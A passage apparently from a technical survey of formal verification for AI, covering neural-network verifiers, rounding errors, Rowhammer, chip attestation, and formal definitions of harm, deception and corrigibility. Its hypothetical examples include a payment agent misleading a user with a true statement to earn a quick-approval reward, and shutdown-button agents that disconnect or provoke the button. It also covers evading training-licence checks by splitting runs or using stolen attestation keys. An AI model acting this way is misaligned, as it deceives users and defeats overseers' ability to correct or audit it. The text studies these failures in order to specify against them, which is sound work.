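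α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit networks, with 110 against 62. Tracking differences also gave no advantage for top-1 equivalence. In three of the CERN cases, both tools could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident, which is of little practical use.

A single input in the region can break even ε-equivalence. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) therefore requires only that the outputs be close for a given share of inputs. For a three-layer digit-recognition network, 1,024 units wide, it could guarantee this for 99.99% of the inputs in a region where each pixel varies by up to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 shades of grey. An earlier method reached 0.021. A network of this size has two or three million weights, whereas large language models have billions.

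The guarantees are also conservative. In an example from Li and colleagues, an input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Their method guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 23.6% of input values, and the earlier method guarantees 13.9%. A direct calculation gives 77.8%, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.556. Direct calculation is harder with hundreds of input variables. A guarantee that covers only a share of inputs is also weak protection against an attacker, who can search for the exceptions.

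Intel re-ran its proofs nightly or weekly as the design changed, and proofs about neural networks may also be partly reusable when the network changes. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed version. This worked better after quantization than after pruning, which changes the pattern of active units more.

Equivalence checking fits the software that trains large models better, because that software has a true reference design. Developers write a model as if it ran on one machine, then split the work over many chips, and a mistake in the split can spoil training without any error message. The single-machine version is the reference. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) represents both versions as graphs of operations and applies rules of algebra until their outputs match, or highlights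 the operations that don't. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes *TrainVerify*, which similarly proves that a distributed training plan is mathematically equivalent to a logical specification of the model. The proofs leave out rounding errors and faulty hardware, and they establish only that the developers trained the model they wrote down, not what that model learns.

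### Contracts between blocks

Large chips are too complicated to verify in one piece. An assume-guarantee contract lets engineers verify each block separately, by stating what the block assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They then check that the neighbours' guarantees cover the assumptions.

The Cedar version of the payment rule needed such a contract, because Cedar relies on another program to keep the payment records up to date. Call the two programs the gate and the ledger:

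| Block | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The record shows every payment released so far | It releases no payment twice |
| Ledger | The gate reports every payment it releases | It updates the record before the gate handles the next order |

Each block relies on the other, but induction keeps the argument from being circular. The record is correct at the start. If both blocks have kept their contracts up to order n, the gate decides order n + 1 from a correct record, and the ledger updates the record before order n + 2. This reasoning works for safety properties but can fail for liveness properties. Suppose the agent promises to send the details of a bill once the account holder approves it, and the account holder promises to approve it once the details arrive. Both can keep their promises forever without the agent sending the details or the account holder approving the bill.

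Assumptions are easy to get wrong. Intel automatically turned every assumption in its proofs into a checker that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and Kaivola and colleagues found many assumptions that needed correcting. Developers of AI agents could do the same by logging every violated assumption in tests and in real use. But logging violations wouldn't catch a bug like Intel's third, where both sides satisfied a contract that was itself wrong.

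The language model is the difficult block because few guarantees about it can be proved. The safest contract is the one already used for the payment agent, which allows the model to order any payment at any time. This contract also lets a developer replace the model without redoing the proof. But the developer can't use it to prove anything useful about tasks that only the model can do, such as describing a bill honestly.

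### Coverage

A set of proofs can succeed and still leave much of a design unchecked. Coverage tools measure how much by finding which parts of the design the proofs used, or by the mutation method described earlier.

Suppose the payment gate checks the payment number, the recipient, the amount and whether the bill has already been paid, and the only assertion is that money goes to the approved recipient. The proof uses only the first two checks, so coverage is two out of four, and the report shows the engineer that assertions about amounts and repeat payments are missing. A similar report might have exposed the signal that Intel's specification left open. But coverage can't reveal that the gate lacks a check, such as a 30-day limit on approvals, because there is no code for the tool to mark as unused.

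A developer can check which of an AI agent's tools and events the rules mention. If the agent has 40 tools and the rules mention 12, each of the other 28 needs either a rule or a reason for not having one.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced a coverage measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of units that become active in at least one test. It resembles counting which lines of a program the tests have run. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the measure in 2020 and found that tests designed to increase it detected fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. Running a line of code usually tests some identifiable function, whereas activating a unit may not test anything that matters.

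### Where the likeness fails

These methods work well on circuits because circuits have a reference design, discrete states and known module boundaries. Of these three features, a trained network has only discrete states.

A neural network has discrete states because computers store its numbers in a limited number of bits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 2⁶²⁷² possible values, which is finite but far more than the 2¹⁶⁰ inputs of Intel's instruction. Nobody could test 2¹⁶⁰ cases either, but Intel covered them by using the structure of the circuit, so size alone doesn't determine whether verification is possible. Solvers can use some of the structure of small networks too, as the next section explains.

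A deeper problem is the lack of a reference design. A division circuit has to match the definition of division, but there is no comparable definition for detecting fraud. The original network can serve as the reference for its compressed version, but a network proven equivalent will have the same mistakes as the original, such as missing a certain kind of scam.

Module boundaries matter because they let Intel's engineers divide the chip at interfaces that were already documented. Training produces no such interfaces between the parts of a network. But an agent as a whole has boundaries between the model, its tools, the payment gate and the bank, and assertions, contracts and coverage are most useful at those boundaries.

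### Faults below the digital model

Hardware proofs usually treat a circuit as zeros and ones, but a real memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can make charge leak from the rows beside it. If enough leaks before the memory's next refresh, a bit flips, even though no program wrote to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced these errors, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of 129 memory modules, and attackers have since used them to take control of computers.

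Suppose the payment agent stores an approved amount of 40 pounds. Flipping the bit worth 256 changes the amount to 296 pounds, which the gate will then release. Every proof about the program remains valid, because each assumes that memory returns the last value written to it.

Neural networks are also vulnerable to memory faults. In 2025, Chris Lin and colleagues used the Rowhammer attack to flip bits in an Nvidia graphics card's memory, and a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping one exponent bit can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655.

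Engineers can extend the model with a rule that a bit may flip once its neighbours have been read N times between refreshes, and then prove that a protective circuit always refreshes the row before that point. But N comes from measurements. It fell from 139,000 in the 2014 study to under 10,000 in some chips by 2020 as manufacturers packed cells more tightly, so a proof for one generation of memory may not hold for the next.

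### Verified hardware for AI governance

Some researchers want to use chips to enforce rules about AI. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed "provably compliant hardware", which would operate only if it had a proof that certain conditions were met. That year Yonadav Shavit also proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the network they are training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of the training. A more detailed design by James Petrie and colleagues, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, adds a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and can restrict its use.

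A basic rule of this kind is that no large training run may take place without a licence for it, which has the same form as the payment rule. Here the gate is in the chip, and its logic could be small enough to verify. "Large training run" is a harder predicate, since a developer might split one run into several that each stay under the limit.

Other proposals only require the chip to attest to its use. An inspector sends the chip a nonce, and the chip uses a secret key to sign a reply containing the nonce and a description of the software it is running. The nonce is new each time, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

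Manufacturers have built some of the parts that could help enforce limits on AI training. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can sign a report on its own firmware, a process called attestation. In 2022 Xupeng Li and colleagues verified prototype firmware for Arm's protected computing system, which also uses attestation. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software to estimate where its chips are. However, no AI chip on sale is known to have a machine-checked proof that it enforces limits on training.

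The owner of the chip may also be the attacker, with unlimited time and physical access. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel processors, and could use them to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker with a stolen key can put a valid signature on a false report, and a proof about the firmware doesn't prevent this. Petrie and colleagues would put the hardware in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Engineers would have to establish the enclosure's strength by trying to break into it.

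## Specifying and verifying neural networks

Nobody designs the inside of a trained network, but people can still state what its outputs should be for particular inputs. If f is the function that the network computes, most of these properties have the form

for every input x in region P, the output f(x) is in region Q

P usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one.

### Robustness and collision avoidance

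The most widely studied property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Suppose a network gives an image a score for each category and chooses the highest, and that it puts image x₀ in category c. It is robust at x₀ within a distance ε if:

for every image x: if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other category j

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 256 shades of grey. Interest in this property began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer.

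Other properties concern the network's task. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its original lookup table took more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

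In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an aircraft straight ahead and approaching:

- **Region P:** the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's is at least 960.
- **Region Q:** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

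An engineer can write this property because all five inputs are physical quantities. It is still weak, since a network that always advised turning left would satisfy it, even when that turn caused a collision.

### Why exact checking is hard

Many networks have units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If we fix which units output zero, the network becomes linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly determine whether a violating input exists for that combination. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 units.

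A violation is easy to confirm once somebody supplies the right combination, so the search for one belongs to the class of problems called NP. Katz and colleagues proved that this search is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, by translating 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c".

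In one translation, the network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. It also has a unit for each clause. The unit for the clause above computes ReLU(b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 for every other choice of true and false values. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these units, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause is true.

Variable values such as 0.5 would break this encoding, so a second output, y₂, excludes them. For each variable a, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and y₂ is the sum of these expressions. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

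This result concerns the worst case. The annual competition VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from such formulas, with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them.

### Bounds and branching

Most verifiers avoid going through the combinations by calculating bounds. Take a network with one input x between 0.4 and 0.6 and the output

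y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

and suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0.3. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each part separately:

1. 2x − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(2x − 1) is between 0 and 0.2.
2. 1 − 2x is also between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(1 − 2x) is between 0 and 0.2.
3. The sum y is therefore between 0 and 0.4.

Interval bounds don't prove the property, although it is true. The two ReLU outputs can't both be positive, so y never exceeds 0.2, but interval bounds don't account for both depending on the same x. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves this. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 0.2. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the second is 0 and the first is at most 0.2. So y ≤ 0.2 on both halves, which proves y ≤ 0.3.

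A better kind of bound makes the split unnecessary here. For z = 2x − 1 between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line 0.5z + 0.1, and ReLU(−z) never exceeds −0.5z + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels the z terms and gives y ≤ 0.2. Zonotopes allow similar cancellation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several directions. Two quantities that depend on the same input share a direction, so their movements can cancel.

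Leading tools combine such bounds with branching:

1. Search for a counterexample with a fast attack, and stop if it finds one.
2. Calculate bounds on the output, and stop if they prove the property.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and repeat for each half.

When the input is an image with thousands of pixels, splitting the range of each pixel is impractical, so tools usually split on a unit instead, creating one branch where its ReLU outputs zero and another where it passes its input through unchanged. Once every unit is fixed in a branch, the network is linear there and the tool can get an exact answer. In the worst case, a network with n ReLU units takes 2ⁿ branches, but good bounds usually let the tool resolve most branches without splitting them further.

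### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

VNN-LIB is the competition's language for properties. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the tool tries to prove that none exists. For the network above:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.3))
```

If no input meets all three conditions, y is always below 0.3. The answer "unsat" therefore means that the property holds.

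The first version of the language was so limited that people sometimes changed the network to suit it. It had no sines or cosines, for example, so researchers studying power grids built their equations into extra layers of the network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and types, and a property can refer to several networks or several runs of one network. Users can therefore state hyperproperties, such as that raising an input never lowers the output. On a new set of 50 hyperproperty problems for ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample in every case.

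Vehicle, a language by Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke and colleagues, is closer to the way an engineer would state a requirement. ACAS Xu networks don't receive a distance in feet. The software first subtracts an average and divides by a range, so 1,500 feet becomes about −0.3035, and a VNN-LIB file has to contain that number. In Vehicle, the engineer describes the conversion once and then writes property 3 roughly like this:

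```
property3 = forall x . directlyAhead x and movingTowards x
              => not (advises clearOfConflict x)
```

Vehicle translates a property into queries for a verifier, a penalty for use in training, and a statement for the proof assistant Agda. One Agda proof built this way shows that a simulated car with a neural controller stays on the road in a crosswind, given limits on the wind and on sensor error. Agda doesn't recheck the verifier's answer, so the proof depends on the verifier being correct.

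### What current tools can solve

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months mostly by directing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 3,108. The next two tools solved 79% and 78%. Finding a counterexample also counts as solving a problem, so a solved problem doesn't always mean that the network passed. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

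| Networks | Parameters in each network | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

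The largest network was easier than some of the smallest, partly because some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. The overall share of 94% also depends on which problems people submitted. The best score was only 38 out of 60 on one set, which uses classifiers trained to be robust and deliberately includes images that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds.

A tool can also be wrong, and the organizers usually learn of a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, so it received full marks, but the designers of that set had already removed the images with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers on other sets, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, and NeuralSAT gave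 94 that were either incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does.

### Proofs about the wrong kind of number

Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, although computers round them, for instance to multiples of 8 near 100 million in the usual 32-bit format. Suppose part of a fraud detector computes

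y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

and the property is that y ≥ 1 for every x from 1 to 3. With real numbers, y equals x and the property is true. On a computer, x + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000 and y is 0 for every x in the range. The proof is valid, but it concerns a different function from the one the computer runs.

Real networks rarely contain such large numbers unless somebody puts them there, but an attacker could do that. Even small rounding errors matter when an input is close to the boundary between two answers. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched near that boundary and found images that fooled a trained network, although an exact verifier had certified the network as robust for those images.

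A safer method is to bound the rounding error and prove a stronger property. If rounding can change y by at most 0.01, a proof over the real numbers that y ≥ 1.01 guarantees y ≥ 1 on the computer. The verifier must also round its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does this when it runs on a CPU.

The competition's rules only partly solve the problem. Since 2026 a counterexample has to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organizers compute its output with one fixed piece of software. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still scores, but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so the answer in some borderline cases depends on the computer.

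### Transformers and language models

Large language models are transformers, which are much harder to verify than plain ReLU networks, partly because their attention layers multiply together two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k are each between −1 and 1. Both q − k + 1 and k − q + 1 are valid upper bounds on the product qk. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is −1. The bound q − k + 1 gives exactly −1, but k − q + 1 gives 3. At q = 1 and k = −1, the two values swap, so neither bound is always tighter.

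The smaller of the two bounds is always better, but the minimum function isn't linear, and the method depends on linear bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) rewrites the minimum of a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), so that existing methods for bounding ReLU apply. This gave more precise results on most of 1,400 robustness tasks, but took longer. The ten models were all small text classifiers, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

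*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible input. This is impractical for text. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A verifier that uses the model's weights can avoid trying every input, but so far only for small regions of inputs.

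Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified that the next token predicted by the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) stays the same under small changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. The changes they mainly tested were 3–7% of the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so they cover no sentence except the original. The certificates depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and doubled for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

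Their results about GPT-2's first layer don't depend on that estimate. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, as detectors of repeated words. Under very small changes to the input, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, while the other provably did so in only one. This method can therefore distinguish parts of a network that look alike when researchers examine one input at a time.

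Because the units of a language model are hard to interpret, researchers often train a replacement for part of the model, made of features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far such replacements can depart from GPT-2's real computation when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The gap was larger in later layers. A different training method cut the proven bound by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

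Current verifiers can't carry a region of inputs through the whole model, so each layer had to be verified separately, using a region built from sample sentences. The verification doesn't cover a sentence whose internal values fall outside that region.

### A robust network can be wrong

Even a perfect verifier would need a property to check, and for most neural network tasks, nobody can write one. There is no formula for deciding which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and if there were, engineers could use it in place of the network. Robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem. It requires only that similar images get the same answer, whatever that answer is.

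Suppose a simple network reports a pedestrian whenever the average brightness of an image is above 0.5. A car's camera photographs a person in a dark coat at night, and the image has an average brightness of 0.2. If each pixel may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, the average can't rise above about 0.231. The network is provably robust on this photograph because no allowed change alters its output, but that output misses the pedestrian.

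Researchers often include the correct answer for each test image, as judged by people, in the specification. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it is provably robust. One competition network classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. This guarantee applies to those images and provides little information about new ones. Even the larger limit of 8/255 is too small to cover a black-and-white edge moving by one pixel, which changes some pixel values by 1, about 32 times that limit. Another set of problems covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

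Some researchers use a second network, called a generator, to define the images that a property covers. In one set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers for other features of the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The property is that the network being verified estimates a distance close to the true one. This is much nearer to what a driver cares about, and two tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a lorry on its side. The generator therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

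### Compact proofs from interpretability

Bound propagation uses no knowledge of how a network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such knowledge leads to shorter proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, with one attention layer each, to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. They then set out to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

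Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the amount of computation the program does. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation.

In these networks, the attention layer gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can therefore group the inputs by their largest number, their last number and one other, and bound the worst case in each group. In the table, v is the number of possible values (64), k is the length of each input (4) and d is the width of the network (32). The accuracies are approximate averages.

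| Proof | Growth in cost | Value of the formula | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | vᵏ⁺¹ × k × d | 137 billion | Over 99% |
| Use the grouping | v³ × k² | 4.2 million | Over 90% |
| Also simplify the weights | v² × (k² + d) | 0.2 million | Just over 80% at best |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on a neural network's accuracy. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The shortest proofs gave lower bounds of less than 50%.

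The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covers. A proof has to assume that all the errors from this part push in the worst direction. If 100 errors can each change a score by 0.1, the proof must allow for a change of 10, although random errors would typically add up to about 1. Over many layers, these allowances can easily grow until the bound is useless.

Some of the same researchers have continued this work on other small networks. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how the ReLU layer of a network for modular (clock-style) addition approximates an integral, and used this to bound the layer's behaviour with little computation. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine permutations. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. Explanations from earlier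 papers gave no useful bound, so attempting a proof can also test whether an explanation is complete.

### Should anyone try to verify the weights?

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, considers proofs about the learned component a "nonstarter" and prefers to verify the software around it. Dougherty reads the compact-proofs paper as close to a negative result, because proofs about leading transformers would take too many resources. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argued in 2024 that verifying model weights is intractable, since even a small model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. By contrast, *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using formal methods to prove that trained models are safe, guide their training and explain how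 they work.

Dougherty's conclusion fits the evidence on large models, mainly because nobody has explained a large model completely enough to keep the leftover errors small, even after two years of follow-up work. The growth in computation matters less, since v³ is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ with GPT-2's vocabulary, and a modern graphics processor can do that many operations in seconds or minutes.

The competition results support Hatfield-Dodds's point about size. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool left 77 of 200 problems unsolved for vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters. A proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers still applies to the actual model if it leaves enough margin for rounding error, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in calling such proofs irrelevant. But many tools don't calculate the margin needed.

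The position paper's argument for proving safety is sound for small networks with meaningful inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, where tools settled all 186 problems and found 47 violations. Its argument for guiding training also has good support, because networks trained with verification in mind are much easier to verify. However, this training can reduce accuracy. A competition classifier trained this way for changes of 8/255 got only 57% of ordinary test images right, and its certified accuracy was 35%. The work on GPT-2 gives some support to the third use, explanation, although much of what it found is that existing explanations are fragile.

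Faster verifiers would not settle the disagreement, because large models also lack specifications. Zheng and colleagues, who include one of the competition's organizers, recommend proving properties of the parts of a system that people can specify, rather than of the large model itself. One such part might be a small network that screens messages for a language model, like the sentence filters in the competition. One of those filters should recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, however the user words the question.

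To specify that a filter should give the same answer however a question is worded, researchers wrote variations of each question, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. The filter has to give the same answer everywhere in the box. It has only 4,000 parameters, so it is easy to verify, and the two best tools settled all 1,080 problems. In 662 of them, the filter failed somewhere in the box. Some of those failures may not matter, because a box also contains points that match no real sentence. Where the filter passed, the proof covers a new wording only if the language model, which nobody has verified, maps it to a point inside the box.

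## Specifying effects on people and the physical world

Most of the properties so far concern what a program outputs or which actions it releases. People care more about what happens next, such as whether Ana keeps her flat or a patient recovers. Stating these requirements formally involves defining words such as "harm" and describing mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, deception and corrigibility, but each works well in some cases and badly in others.

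### Counterfactual harm

In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson defined harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Their definition needs a causal model, a default action (such as doing nothing), and a utility U that scores outcomes for the person concerned. If an action led to outcome y, its harm is

h = E[max(0, U(y′) − U(y))]

Here y′ is the outcome that the default action would have produced for the same person in the same circumstances, and E averages over whatever the model leaves uncertain about y′. Swapping U(y′) and U(y) gives the action's benefit.

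Suppose half of all untreated patients recover from a disease and the rest die. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. Drug B cures 80% and kills 20%. Neither drug's effect depends on whether the patient would have recovered anyway. With survival scored as 1 and death as 0, the averages are:

| Treatment | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
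| Drug A | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drug B | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A trial that counts only survivors can't distinguish the two drugs. But drug B kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it, and the definition counts those deaths as harm. An agent that subtracts some multiple of h from its objective would therefore choose drug A.

Whether an agent caused harm depends on the default action, which the definition doesn't specify. Suppose the payment agent fails to pay Ana's rent and she loses her flat. The agent did no harm if the default is that nobody pays, but a great deal of harm if the default is prompt payment.

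The definition also gives a doubtful answer when another cause would have had the same effect. If a faulty agent sends 100 pounds of Ana's money to a stranger, and a thief with her card details would have taken the same 100 pounds an hour later, then h = 0 because she would have lost the money anyway. In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed another definition, based on whether the action actually caused an outcome below some acceptable level. This handles the example of the thief, but somebody has to choose the acceptable level.

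### Deception in causal games

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception using causal games, which are causal models that also show what each agent observes, chooses and wants. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim p if:

1. S intentionally influences T's decision.
2. T believes p, and p is false.
3. S does not believe p.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour, so the definitions can apply to a machine whether or not it has a mind. An agent believes p if it acts as though p were true and would act differently on learning that p was false. An agent intends an effect if, roughly, the agent would have had no reason to choose its action had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

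Suppose the payment agent earns a reward for quick approvals. It tells Ana that the water company can disconnect customers who don't pay. This is true, but Ana concludes that she is about to lose her water and approves the bill at once. The agent then schedules the payment for the following week, as it would if there were no hurry. All three conditions hold, although the agent never said anything false.

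If Ana would have approved the bill at the same moment anyway, her behaviour doesn't show what she believed, and the definition doesn't settle the case. The definition also excludes accidents. An agent that leaves out the due date while shortening its messages to save her time may unintentionally give her the same false belief. To rule that out, a designer needs a property about Ana's beliefs that applies whatever the agent's reasons.

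### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to specify this for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its job until somebody presses the button, then stop. It should neither prevent nor provoke a press, and any agents it builds should behave the same way.

Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its job and 0 for shutting down when someone presses a button. It has a reason to block the button. If shutting down scores 20, it has a reason to get someone to press it. One proposal, called utility indifference, corrects the scores so that the agent expects 10 either way. The agent gains nothing by influencing whether anyone presses the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If disconnecting the button makes the job slightly easier and raises its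 score to 10.1, the agent will disconnect it. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

In 2025, Aran Nayebi proposed giving an agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. A higher task score can't outweigh losing the off-switch, so the agent doesn't disable the switch to do its task better. Nayebi proved a bound on the chance of a violation even if the agent learns its scores with small errors. The proof doesn't show how to keep the errors small in situations unlike those the agent learned from. Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility.

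### Formal, informal and unspecifiable safety

Each of these definitions replaces one difficult word with several others, such as "utility", "default" and "low impact". Some of the replacements are easier to state exactly, and others are not. Safety requirements fall into three groups, according to how exactly anyone can currently state them:

| Can people specify it? | Example | What a designer can do |
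|---|---|---|
| Formally | The agent pays only approved bills | Prove it, or enforce it with a monitor |
| Only informally | The agent never misleads Ana | Have people or models judge examples, and measure how often they are wrong |
| Not at all | Advice from millions of agents does not gradually weaken people's ability to decide for themselves | Limit what the agents can do, and keep their actions reversible |

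People can recognize most misleading messages, but nobody can write a rule that identifies them all. In the last example, people would disagree about what counts as a violation and might not notice one for years. A requirement can move between groups, and Ward and colleagues, for example, were trying to move deception into the first group.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale, ranking specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal rule about something limited, like the payment rule. Level 4 is a logical formula in which neural networks decide some of the predicates. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, which would cover everything people might want in every context.

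A designer can replace a difficult predicate with a proxy that is easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop tracking the real concern once a system optimizes for it. For example, a care home might use "no resident complains" as a proxy for "no resident comes to harm", which an AI could satisfy by making it harder to complain.

Sometimes a requirement is easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be stated using only the positions of the car and the people around it. Proving it also requires a model of how those people move.

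### Chlipala's case for leaving people out

Chlipala (2026), in *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, extends the argument for end-to-end verification and suggests that the top-level specification of an AI system need not mention people at all. The engineering argument has four steps:

1. Human values are complicated, and evolution did not select them for being easy to express in code. To an engineer, people are a complex legacy system, the worst kind of thing to put in a specification.
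2. A complicated specification also complicates the program and the proof. If it covers N separate concerns, the proof may have to deal with every pair of them. Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.
3. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by verifying a larger system whose specification is simpler, as when a proof that also covers the compiler no longer has to mention the semantics of C.
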